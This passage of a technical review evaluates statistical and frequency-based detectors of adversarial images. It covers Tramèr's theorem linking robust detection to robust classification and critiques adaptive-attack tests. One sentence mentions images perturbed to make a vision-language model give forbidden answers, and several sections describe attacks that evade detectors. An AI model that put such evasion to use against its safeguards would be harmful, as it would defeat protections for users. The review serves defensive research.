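The detector that subtracts the local average from each pixel and divides the result by the local contrast is an attempt to find a stable quantity of this kind. In *Detect and Defense Against Adversarial Examples in Deep Learning*, Kherchouche, Fezza and Hamidouche describe each image by 18 numbers. Two give the width and shape of the distribution of the adjusted pixel values. The other 16, four for each of four directions, describe the products of neighbouring values. If the adjusted values of neighbouring pixels tend to have the same sign, their products are mostly positive, and a perturbation that ignores this pattern changes the balance of positive and negative products.

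For each dataset, Kherchouche and colleagues trained a classifier on 1,000 clean images and PGD versions of them. They tested it on equal numbers of clean images and images that had fooled the network. The classifier detected every FGSM, PGD and CW image on MNIST and CIFAR-10. On Tiny ImageNet, it detected every FGSM and PGD image and 98% of CW images. The false alarm rate was 1.9% on MNIST, 2.0% on CIFAR-10 and 2.3% on Tiny ImageNet.

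Performance therefore hardly fell from simple digits to colour pictures in 200 classes. But the attacks were fairly strong. The PGD attacks on the complete defence, which adds a denoising step to the detector, used an ε of 0.3 on MNIST and 0.03 on the other datasets. The CW attacks used κ values of 20 and 50, and Kherchouche and colleagues say they tested the detector under the same conditions. High-confidence images usually need larger perturbations, so the 98% doesn't show that the detector would catch the faint CW images that defeated other pixel-based tests.

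The largest pictures were also only 64 × 64 pixels. The detector did just as well on MNIST, although digits on a blank background aren't natural scenes, so it may have learned what clean images look like in each dataset more than any properties common to photographs.

### Borrowing from the search for hidden messages

Steganography hides a message in a picture by slightly changing its pixel values, and steganalysis looks for traces of those changes. *Detecting Adversarial Examples* (2018) proposed using steganalysis and methods from image forensics to detect adversarial images. Liu, Zhang and colleagues tested the idea on 40,000 ImageNet photographs in *Detection based Defense against Adversarial Examples from the Steganalysis Point of View* (2018).

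Their simpler set of features, called SPAM, has 686 numbers:

1. Subtract each pixel's value from its neighbour's, on the 0-to-255 scale, and keep only differences between −3 and 3.
2. For every pair of successive differences, find how often each possible third difference follows. Three differences with seven possible values each give 7³ = 343 combinations.
3. Do this in eight directions. Average the results for the four horizontal and vertical directions and, separately, for the four diagonal ones.

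In a smooth patch of sky, two zero differences between neighboring pixels are usually followed by a third. A perturbation that raises some pixel values and lowers others breaks up these runs of zeros, even if it changes each pixel by only one or two levels.

The larger set, the Spatial Rich Model (SRM), predicts each pixel from its neighbours in 45 ways and counts patterns in the errors, which gives 34,671 features. Liu and colleagues also made an enhanced version that uses the classifier to estimate which pixels an attacker would probably change and gives those pixels more weight.

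For each attack, they trained a separate detector on 25,000 photographs and their adversarial versions, and tested it on 10,000 others. The classifier was VGG-16. Each cell of the table gives the detection rate followed by the false alarm rate.

| Attack on ImageNet | SPAM | SRM | Enhanced SRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, ε = 2/255 | 94.3% / 5.1% | 97.9% / 2.4% | 98.1% / 1.9% |
| BIM, ε = 2/255 | 94.1% / 6.0% | 97.0% / 3.3% | 97.2% / 2.9% |
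| DeepFool | 84.8% / 14.5% | 94.9% / 5.6% | 95.3% / 5.0% |
| CW, κ = 0 | 67.8% / 30.4% | 90.9% / 11.9% | 93.4% / 7.7% |

These are good results on large photographs against small perturbations, including those from the CW attack that stops at the decision boundary. At ε = 8/255, the enhanced version detected 99.4% of FGSM images with a false alarm rate of 0.7%. But SafetyNet, an older detector based on which units inside the classifier are active, was barely better than chance against CW in the same test, so large photographs didn't make detection easy for every method.

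Liu and colleagues write that their method can't do very well on MNIST and CIFAR-10 because the images are too small, though they give no figures. This is the reverse of Sutanto and Lee's claim, but it is plausible because small images provide little data. One colour channel of a CIFAR-10 image has 32 rows, each with 29 runs of three successive differences, or 928 runs in all. That averages fewer than three runs for each of the 343 combinations. A channel of a 224 × 224 photograph has 49,504 runs, or about 144 per combination, so its frequencies are much more reliable.

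Using a separate detector for each attack is harder in practice than in a test, because a defender doesn't know which attack is coming. Liu and colleagues suggest running several detectors side by side. Together, the four enhanced detectors in the table would flag about 16% of clean photographs if their false alarms were independent, or about 8% if they always erred on the same pictures.

How the images were stored could also affect the results. ImageNet photographs are JPEGs, and JPEG compression leaves regular traces in the small pixel differences that these features measure. An attack disturbs those traces, but so would an ordinary edit, and compressing the adversarial image again might restore some of them. Liu and colleagues don't report recompressing both the clean and adversarial images before the test, or say whether they rounded the DeepFool and CW images to whole pixel values. If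 they didn't round them, the fractional values were an artificial clue to which images were adversarial.

Li and Li's filter-statistics detector was another early success on large photographs, having done well on ImageNet against an older attack.

### Fourier spectra

A Fourier transform rewrites an image as a sum of waves, from gradual changes in brightness to fine stripes. For a square colour channel X with N pixels on each side, it is

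F(l, k) = Σ X(m, n) · exp(−2πi (lm + kn) / N)

where the sum runs over all pixel positions (m, n). Each F(l, k) is a complex number. Its magnitude gives the strength of one wave, and its phase gives the position of the crests.

For example, a row of four grey pixels, each with value 0.5, has Fourier magnitudes of 2, 0, 0 and 0. If an attack adds 0.01 to the first and third pixels and subtracts 0.01 from the other two, the average stays the same, but the magnitude of the finest wave rises from 0 to 0.04. Swapping the raised and lowered pixels gives the same magnitude. This helps a detector because attacks change different places in different pictures.

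*SpectralDefense* (Harder, Pfreundt and colleagues, 2021) trained a logistic regression on the 3,072 Fourier magnitudes of each CIFAR-10 image. With ε = 0.03, the AUC was 0.997 for FGSM, 0.978 for BIM and 0.979 for PGD. For BIM, the figures imply a false alarm rate of about 6.5% at a detection rate of 93.5%. The AUC was only 0.61 for DeepFool and 0.56 for CW. The test paired every adversarial image with its clean original, so the two sets didn't differ in subject, size or earlier compression.

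Most of the useful evidence was in the middle frequencies. Against BIM, the lowest quarter of the frequencies gave an AUC of 0.54 and the highest quarter 0.59, while each of the two middle quarters gave at least 0.98. To catch the fainter attacks, Harder and colleagues also took Fourier transforms of the classifier's filter outputs. The phases of these transforms gave AUCs of 0.92 for DeepFool and 0.93 for CW on CIFAR-10, and 0.84 for both on CIFAR-100. The researchers left ImageNet to future work.

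Lorenz, Harder and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting AutoAttack Perturbations in the Frequency Domain*, took that step. They used AutoAttack, which also appeared in the batch tests, and report "detection accuracy" of 99.3% on ImageNet at ε = 8/255 for the version that sees only pixels. That number is a detection rate. They don't give false alarm rates, but they do give the F1 score, which combines both kinds of error:

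F1 = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + misses + false alarms)

With equal numbers of clean and adversarial images, an F1 of 87.1% and a detection rate of 99.3% imply that the detector flagged about 29% of clean photographs. The table lists the false positive rates calculated in the same way from their other results. The "pixels" columns are for the image's spectrum, and the "features" columns are for spectra from inside the classifier.

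| Dataset | ε | Attack success | Pixels: detected | Pixels: false alarms | Features: detected | Features: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 100% | 100% | 4% | 100% | 2% |
| | 4/255 | 100% | 99.7% | 13% | 95.0% | 2% |
| | 2/255 | 93.1% | 94.7% | 28% | 95.0% | 26% |
| | 1/255 | 49.6% | 77.3% | 41% | 62.7% | 38% |
| ImageNet | 8/255 | 100% | 99.3% | 29% | 98.7% | 5% |
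| | 4/255 | 100% | 91.3% | 45% | 97.3% | 10% |
| | 2/255 | 100% | 72.0% | 67% | 83.3% | 19% |
| | 1/255 | 99.9% | 56.3% | 55% | 69.3% | 35% |

The pixel version's results support Sutanto and Lee. At every ε compared, it did worse on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10, and at 2/255 it flagged clean ImageNet photographs almost as often as adversarial ones. The version that uses features did nearly as well on ImageNet as on CIFAR-10, except at 1/255, where it did slightly better on ImageNet.

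An attacker also needs less noise on ImageNet. With ε = 0.5/255, AutoAttack fooled the ImageNet classifier on 96.9% of images but the CIFAR-10 classifier on only 12.3%. At that ε, neither version of the detector did much better than chance. Testing both datasets at the same ε therefore overstates how well the detector works on ImageNet, because a careful attacker would choose a smaller ε there.

A shortage of training images may partly explain why the pixel version performs poorly. The spectrum of a 224 × 224 photograph has 150,528 magnitudes, 49 times as many as that of a CIFAR-10 image. Lorenz and colleagues used 1,500 samples for each CIFAR-10 attack, 1,200 of them for training, and their ImageNet detection rates are consistent with the same sample sizes. Liu and colleagues trained on 25,000 photographs and did far better with a small set of pixel features, but they tested different attacks.

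In the same comparison, LID and Mahalanobis distance did badly on small images as well as large ones. Their F1 scores were 46 to 53% on CIFAR-10 and 45 to 66% on ImageNet, below the 67% that flagging every image as adversarial would give.

### Separating size from variety

CIFAR-10 and ImageNet differ in both image size and content. In *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?*, Lorenz, Straßel and colleagues (2021) help to separate the two by shrinking the same ImageNet photographs to 32, 64 and 128 pixels on each side and training the same type of network at each size. The table gives the F1 scores of the pixel version of the Fourier detector at 32 and 64 pixels, with CIFAR-10 for comparison. Tossing a coin gives an F1 of 50%.

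| Pictures | FGSM | BIM | AutoAttack | DeepFool | CW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 32 × 32 | 97.7% | 95.5% | 96.3% | 49.5% | 53.8% |
| ImageNet, 32 × 32 | 90.2% | 78.7% | 79.8% | 48.5% | 50.8% |
| ImageNet, 64 × 64 | 92.6% | 84.3% | 81.4% | 50.8% | 51.9% |

The first two rows compare images of the same size. The three attacks that the detector could catch at all were clearly harder to detect on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10, so something besides size affects detection, either in the images or in the classifiers trained on them. This is consistent with the idea that clean images differ more from one another in a more varied dataset.

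The last two rows use the same photographs at different sizes, and detection improved with size. At 128 × 128, the F1 score for BIM reached 91.4%. Lorenz and colleagues found the same pattern with photographs of celebrities' faces. One possible reason is that larger photographs have more values to average over. Another is that shrinking a photograph squeezes its detail into fewer pixels, so neighbouring pixels differ more and hide a perturbation better.

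For AutoAttack, the detection rate rose from 89% at 32 pixels to 96% at 64 pixels, but the F1 scores imply that the false alarm rate also rose, from about 34% to 39%. Lorenz and colleagues base their conclusions mainly on the share of attacks that both fool the classifier and escape the detector. That measure doesn't count false alarms, so a detector that flagged every picture would get a perfect score.

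Detection of DeepFool and CW stayed near chance at both sizes in the table, and Lorenz and colleagues report that the attacks remained strong at 128 pixels too. *Frequency Centric Defense Mechanisms against Adversarial Examples* (2021) reports that another frequency-based detector also could not confidently detect DeepFool and CW images from ImageNet. The paper attributes this to the attacks adding only the minimum noise needed, an amount that falls sharply per pixel between CIFAR-10's 32 × 32 pictures and photographs at 299 × 299. This is the effect in the second row of the earlier calculation, where a perturbation of fixed L2 size becomes fainter as the picture grows.

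Lorenz and colleagues conclude that AutoAttack at ε = 8/255 is unrealistically strong and too easy to detect to be a good benchmark. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), a study of designing well-behaved image classifiers, cites this criticism to explain why it uses FGSM and PGD instead. But in Lorenz and colleagues' tables, FGSM was the easiest attack to detect, and PGD was about as easy as AutoAttack.

### Fifty-one features

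*FeatureLens* (Yang, Liu and colleagues) uses far fewer features than the other detectors tested on ImageNet. Nine describe the Fourier spectrum, such as the share of its energy in the middle frequencies. Another 39 describe how sharply brightness changes and in which directions, including a histogram with 36 directions. Two more measure edges and texture, and the last is a maximum mean discrepancy score that compares the image with a set of clean ones. A small classifier uses these 51 features to decide whether the image is adversarial. Yang and colleagues tried a support vector machine, a small neural network and XGBoost, which combines many decision trees.

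The experiments used 3,000 clean and 3,000 adversarial images per attack. Three of the adversarial sets came from the FGSM, PGD and CW attacks, and the fourth came from DAmageNet, a ready-made collection of adversarial ImageNet pictures. The abstract reports accuracy of 97.8% to 99.75% on known attacks and 86.17% to 99.6% on new ones. At 99.75% accuracy, the false alarm and miss rates add up to 0.5%.

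The lowest accuracy, 86.17%, came from the small neural network trained on CW and tested on DAmageNet. Its AUC was still 0.992, so it ranked the new adversarial images above nearly all the clean ones, but the threshold it had learned from CW was wrong for DAmageNet. A defender might recover much of the lost accuracy by choosing the threshold using only clean images. XGBoost averaged 92% to 98% on attacks it wasn't trained on, depending on the training attack. Those averages include a mixed test set that also contains the training attack, so they probably overstate how well the detector handles new attacks.

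The results against CW are surprisingly good. XGBoost reached 99.7% with 51 summary numbers, while Liu and colleagues' 34,671 features gave about 93% and the pixel version of the Fourier detector was close to chance. Yang and colleagues give no ε or κ for these attacks in their main text, so they may have used stronger perturbations. In another of their tests, on pictures altered to make a vision-language model give forbidden answers, accuracy was only 86.8% at ε = 16/255 and rose to 94.8% at 64/255. A CW perturbation is usually much fainter than 16/255.

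A difference in file handling could also explain such a high score. Attack software usually produces pictures at the classifier's input size. If the clean photographs had kept their original size, or had been resized or compressed differently, their spectra and edge directions would differ from those of the adversarial pictures for reasons unrelated to the attack. Yang and colleagues don't say in their main text that both sets were processed the same way. A simple control would be to pass clean photographs through the attack software with ε = 0 and see whether the detector flags them.

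Yang and colleagues also give a proof that a straight boundary separates clean from adversarial images in their feature space, provided the attack moves an image further than clean images differ from one another. In the camera noise example, the attack moved the score by 7% while clean images differed by 50%, so it did not meet this condition. The proof also uses a different boundary for each pair, halfway between a clean image and its adversarial version, and any two distinct points can be separated that way. A detector needs one boundary that works for all images, and only the experiments provide evidence about whether one exists.

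### Comparisons across datasets

Comparing detectors from separate papers is difficult because the attacks, classifiers and measures all differ. Aldahdooh and colleagues removed many of these differences by running eight detectors in a single test environment on MNIST, SVHN, CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet. Three of the eight are statistical detectors described above, namely density with dropout uncertainty, LID and natural scene statistics. The attacks included CW at both zero and high confidence. However, the comparison includes no full-sized photographs.

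Training also differed between detectors. Density and LID were trained on the same attack they were tested on, while natural scene statistics was trained only on PGD, at six perturbation sizes. Some unsupervised detectors were set to a false alarm rate of 5% and others to 10%, while one was set to 1% on MNIST and 5% on the other datasets. A higher detection rate may therefore reflect a looser threshold.

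Early studies rarely used images even as large as Tiny ImageNet's. *Anomaly Detection of Adversarial Examples using Class-conditional Generative Adversarial Networks* (2021) notes that most previous studies had used MNIST and CIFAR-10, and that nobody had studied the security properties of Tiny ImageNet in detail. When Sutanto and Lee made their claim, many statistical detectors had no published results on large photographs.

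## Can a detector hold against an attacker who knows about it?

Nearly all the results so far, on both small and large images, come from attacks that ignored the detector. They show that those attacks disturb a particular statistic, but not that every attack has to. The principal component detector catches ordinary attacks on MNIST because they change the blank border of the image, but an attack can make a network classify a seven as a three without changing the border. In 2017, Carlini and Wagner evaded all ten detectors they examined, and doing so required noticeably more distortion only on MNIST.

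An attacker can usually alter an image in many ways without changing the detector's scores. Suppose a detector computes 50 scores from a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values. For small changes, holding all 50 scores fixed rules out at most 50 independent directions and leaves at least 3,022. If the direction that best fools the classifier is unrelated to the scores, the perturbation needs to be only about 1% larger to fool the classifier equally well without changing them.

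An attacker has more trouble keeping scores from inside the classifier fixed, since they tend to change with the label, but has many images to choose from. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, sampled images that an ordinary CIFAR-10 network assigned to one class with over 90% probability. These images varied in about 3,060 dimensions, while real pictures of a class varied in about 10. Many of the sampled images are far from any given photograph, so this doesn't show how many an attacker could reach with a small perturbation.

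No experiment can try every attack. In *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, Florian Tramèr shows another way to check a claim about a detector, by working out what the claim would imply about classifiers.

### From a robust detector to a robust classifier

Tramèr treats a classifier and its detector as one system that either labels an image or rejects it. Here, "detector" means the whole system. It is robust on a clean image x at distance ε if it labels x correctly and, for every image within ε of x, either gives that same label or rejects the image. Rejecting x itself counts as a failure, so a system can't succeed by rejecting everything. An ordinary classifier can't reject images, so to be robust on x it must correctly label every image within ε of x.

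Suppose a detector is robust at distance ε on some share of clean images. The theorem states that we can then build a classifier that is robust at distance ε/2 on at least the same share. Given an input x̂, which an attacker may have altered, the classifier works as follows:

1. Run the detector on x̂. If it accepts x̂, return its label.
2. If it rejects x̂, search the images within ε/2 of x̂ for one that the detector accepts, and return the label of that image.
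3. If there is no such image, guess.

To prove the theorem, take a clean image x on which the detector is robust at ε, and let the attacker move it to x̂, at most ε/2 away. If the detector accepts x̂, its label is right, because x̂ is within ε of x. If it rejects x̂, a full search is sure to find something, because the detector accepts x, and x is within ε/2 of x̂. The search may find some other accepted image, x′, first. By the triangle inequality, which says that a detour through a third point is never shorter than the direct route,

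d(x, x′) ≤ d(x, x̂) + d(x̂, x′) ≤ ε/2 + ε/2 = ε

So x′ is also within ε of x, and the detector rejects every image within that distance that has a wrong label. The classifier therefore returns the right label whichever accepted image it finds.

Suppose each "image" is a single number. The detector labels numbers from 2.5 to 3.5 "cat" and numbers from 5.5 to 8.5 "dog", and rejects everything else. Let a clean cat be at 3, with ε = 2. The detector either labels each number from 1 to 5 "cat" or rejects it, so it is robust on this cat. If the attacker moves the cat by 1, to 4, the detector rejects it. The classifier then searches from 3 to 5, finds accepted numbers only between 3 and 3.5, and returns "cat".

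If the attacker moves the cat by 1.8 instead, to 4.8, the detector still rejects it, but the classifier now searches from 3.8 to 5.8. The detector accepts only dogs in that range, so the classifier returns the wrong label. This is why the classifier's guarantee covers only half the detector's distance.

Error-correcting codes work the same way. Suppose we send 0 as 000 and 1 as 111. The receiver can detect up to two flipped digits, because it takes three flips to turn one codeword into the other. But it can correct only one, by choosing the nearer codeword.

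Tramèr also proves the converse. A classifier that is robust at ε/2 can be turned into a detector by rejecting any input that lies within ε/2 of an image the classifier labels differently. Suppose x̂ is within ε of a clean image x. The midpoint between them is within ε/2 of x, so the classifier labels it correctly. The midpoint is also within ε/2 of x̂, so if the classifier labels x̂ incorrectly, the detector rejects x̂. The detector is therefore robust at ε, though it also rejects clean images that lie too close to a decision boundary. Setting running time aside, being allowed to reject images doubles the distance at which robustness is possible.

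### Slow to run, but no extra data

The search in step 2 is too slow to be practical. Within 4/255 of a CIFAR-10 image, each of the 3,072 values can take up to nine levels, which gives about 10²⁹³¹ possible images. Following gradients would be much faster, but it might miss the ones the detector accepts.

The classifier needs no further training, however, because it uses the finished detector as it is. If the detector learned from 50,000 images, so did the classifier. This matters because robust classifiers seem to be short of data more than of computing power. The usual way to build one is adversarial training, which generates adversarial images during training and teaches the classifier to label them correctly. Tramèr notes that this can reach 100% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10's training images, so the difficulty lies with new images. (Robust accuracy is the share of images that a classifier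 still labels correctly under attack.)

More training data greatly improves robustness. In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, Wu, Song and colleagues trained the same vision transformer on different mixtures of real and generated images. Its robust accuracy at ε = 8/255 rose from 56.9% with only CIFAR-10's own training images to 73.8% when nine-tenths of the training images came from a pool of 50 million generated ones.

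A robust detector that needed little data would therefore be remarkable. The Gaussian process detector needs only 600 examples on top of an ordinarily trained classifier. If it withstood every attack up to some distance, the slow search would turn the detector and classifier into a single classifier robust at half that distance, without the millions of extra images. No one knows how to build such a classifier using unlimited computation at test time, though it hasn't been shown to be impossible.

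### Fourteen published detectors

Tramèr applied the theorem to 14 published detectors. Where the original paper gave only separate error rates, he combined them into a lower bound:

robust accuracy with detection ≥ 1 − (false alarm rate + miss rate + classifier's error rate)

This is a cautious estimate, because it can count the same image more than once. For example, Miller and colleagues claimed results for a CIFAR-10 detector that amount to at least 75% robust accuracy against attacks up to an L2 distance of 2.9. That implies a classifier with 75% robust accuracy at a distance of 1.45. The best classifier Tramèr knew of reached 30% at that distance.

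For 12 of the 14 detectors, the implied classifier was better than the best known classifier. The table shows five of these 12 detectors, all from earlier sections.

| Dataset | Detector | ε | Implied accuracy at ε/2 | Best known classifier at ε/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Extra "adversarial" class | L∞ 0.5 | 98% | 94% |
| MNIST | LID | L2 4.2 | 99% | 72% |
| CIFAR-10 | Density and dropout | L2 2.7 | 43% | 36% |
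| CIFAR-10 | Mahalanobis distance | L∞ 20/255 | 81% | 59% |
| ImageNet | Principal components | L∞ 10/255 | 76% | 30% |

Tramèr describes the implied robustness as "far beyond the state-of-the-art", which fits most of the 12 but not all, since the smallest margin was two percentage points. The last row is also a loose comparison, because Hendrycks and Gimpel tested their detector on Tiny ImageNet rather than full-sized photographs.

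For most of the 14 detectors, Tramèr had to use results against a few fixed attacks in place of worst-case results. Those measurements may be accurate, but if they held for every attack within ε, they would imply a breakthrough in robust classification that the designers hadn't noticed. It's much more likely that some other attack gets through. The pattern holds on MNIST as well as ImageNet, so good results on simple images are no more secure in this respect.

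Certified defences allow a cleaner comparison because they come with a proof that no perturbation within a given distance can succeed. On CIFAR-10, a certified classifier reached 39% at ε = 4/255, and a certified detector reached 37% at ε = 8/255. With both distances doubled, the figures were 33% and 32%. In both cases the detector nearly matched the classifier at twice the distance, so detection helped by almost exactly the factor of two in the theorem.

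### The best robust classifiers today

Classifiers have improved since Tramèr made his comparison, so some of the old claims might look less surprising now. Matthias Hein and the other makers of RobustBench, a public ranking of robust classifiers, warn that tests of robustness are often error-prone and tend to overestimate it. They run AutoAttack on every entry to make the scores comparable. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, gives the top scores in the ranking:

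| Dataset | ε | Robust accuracy | Same classifier, clean images | Best ordinary classifier, clean images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | L∞ 8/255 | 75.28% | 93.6% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | L2 0.5 | 87.28% | 95.51% | 99.5% |
| ImageNet | L∞ 4/255 | 62.12% | 78.80% | 91.0% |

The newest entry in the ranking is from 2024, and a higher ImageNet figure has been published. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) reports 71.0% at the same ε for a billion-parameter model trained on more than a billion images.

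There is little sign of a large improvement since then. Stalder, Grewe and colleagues (2026), in *A combination of noise and bilateral filters*, combined adversarial training with added noise and smoothing. Their defence ranked second on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, but its main gain was in efficiency, as it used about 35% of the training computation of the leading defences. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, chose four high-performing robust ImageNet classifiers to compare with human judgements. The classifiers' robust accuracy at 4/255 ranged from 42.2% to 62.3%.

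Robust accuracy cannot rise as ε grows, so these figures can be compared with claims at nearby distances. The Mahalanobis detector would imply 81% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 10/255, while the best classifier in the ranking has 75.28% at the easier distance of 8/255. The principal component detector would imply 76% at 5/255, still above the 71.0% that Wang and colleagues reached on ImageNet at 4/255. An ImageNet detector by Ma and Liu implied 68% at 1/255, when the best known classifier had 55%. That claim is less surprising now, because Wang and colleagues' classifier scores 71.0% at 4/255 and must therefore score at least as high at 1/255.

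Robust classifiers make more mistakes on clean images than ordinary ones do. The top robust classifier for CIFAR-10 mislabels 6.4% of clean images, compared with 0.5% for the best ordinary classifier. A detector with a 5% false alarm rate would reject almost as many clean images as the robust classifier mislabels, but it would leave the labels of the rest unchanged.

### What the theorem leaves open

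The theorem concerns the worst attack within a fixed distance ε. A detector that catches 98% of images from a CW attack that wasn't designed to evade it implies nothing about classifiers, because those images are only a tiny sample of all the images within ε. The theorem doesn't rule out such a detector, which may be useful against people who run published attack software without adapting it.

The theorem also doesn't prove that robust detectors are impossible. People easily recognise slightly altered pictures, which suggests that robust classification is possible in principle. If so, the converse result implies that robust detection is too. A detector might also be practical to run where the equivalent classifier isn't.

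The proof also requires a distance measure that obeys the triangle inequality. L2 and L∞ do, but the size of a sticker placed on part of an image does not. Two stickers in opposite corners each change one small patch, while the difference between the two resulting images covers both corners. The theorem applies to decisions about single images, so it does not directly limit batch tests such as USAD.

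### How far to trust tests with aware attacks

Some designers test their detectors against attacks that take the detector into account, but a weak attack of this kind can be as misleading as one that ignores the detector. Salvatore and colleagues point out that a classifier's measured robust accuracy is only an upper bound, since somebody may find a stronger attack. The same is true of a detector's results. Detectors also lack a long-established baseline like adversarial training, so an implausibly good score is harder to spot.

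Tramèr gives an example from a 2021 paper by Raghuram and colleagues. Their MNIST detector missed at most 5% of attacks designed with knowledge of it, up to an L2 distance of 8.9, with a false alarm rate of up to 20%. But 8.9 is much more than the average distance from a digit to the nearest digit of another class, so an attacker could replace a typical three with a real eight. The detector accepts about 80% of real digits, so it should flag only about 20% of these replacements, not 95%. The swap wouldn't deceive a person, but it shows that the attack in the test was far weaker than the strongest one allowed.

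MeetSafe, a detector from 2025, combines three scores: the variance along the last principal components, the density of neighbouring images in a few selected features of the classifier, and the change in the classifier's answer after rounding and blurring the image. It fits a mixture of Gaussians to these scores for clean images and flags the most unusual 10%. Its reported accuracy is 96% against classic attacks and 74% against adaptive attacks, in which the attacker knows about the detector.

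The drop from 96% to 74% combines two changes, one in the attack method and one in the attacker's knowledge of the detector. The higher figure appears to come from FGSM, while the aware attack was a version of CW with the detector's score added to its objective. MeetSafe scored 82% against unaware CW on the same kind of CIFAR-10 network, so the attacker's knowledge accounts for about seven points of the drop. In the same experiments, the older detectors, density with dropout, LID and Mahalanobis distance, caught almost none of the aware attacks on CIFAR-10.

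The aware attack seems to have been weak. On another CIFAR-10 network, MeetSafe scored 80% against unaware CW and 90% against the aware version. An attacker who knows about a detector can always use the unaware attack instead, so a well-made aware attack should never be easier to catch. Rounding has a gradient of zero almost everywhere, which may have helped the detector by giving the attack no direction to follow. This kind of obstacle can stop a gradient attack without making the detector robust. The Gaussian process detector's designers wrongly claimed that theirs had one. The test also counted every altered image that the classifier still labelled correctly as a success for MeetSafe.

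Tramèr's bound gives a rough check on the detector's 74.5% accuracy. If the test used equal numbers of clean and adversarial images, that accuracy with 10% false alarms means that about 41% of the attacks succeeded. The classifier mislabelled 11.5% of clean images, so the robust accuracy with detection would be at least 1 − (0.10 + 0.41 + 0.115), or about 37%. The attacks had an L2 limit of 5, so the bound implies a classifier with 37% robust accuracy at half that distance, 2.5. The best classifier in Tramèr's comparison had only 10% at a distance of 2. The 74.5% would therefore be very hard to believe, unless the designers measured distance after rescaling the colours, as software often does. A limit of 5 would then be only about 1.2 on the 0-to-1 scale, and the implied classifier would be unremarkable.

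MeetSafe also had trouble with more varied images, even when the attacker didn't know about the detector. On Tiny ImageNet, with an ordinarily trained network, its accuracy was 95% against FGSM but only 55% against CW, barely better than guessing.
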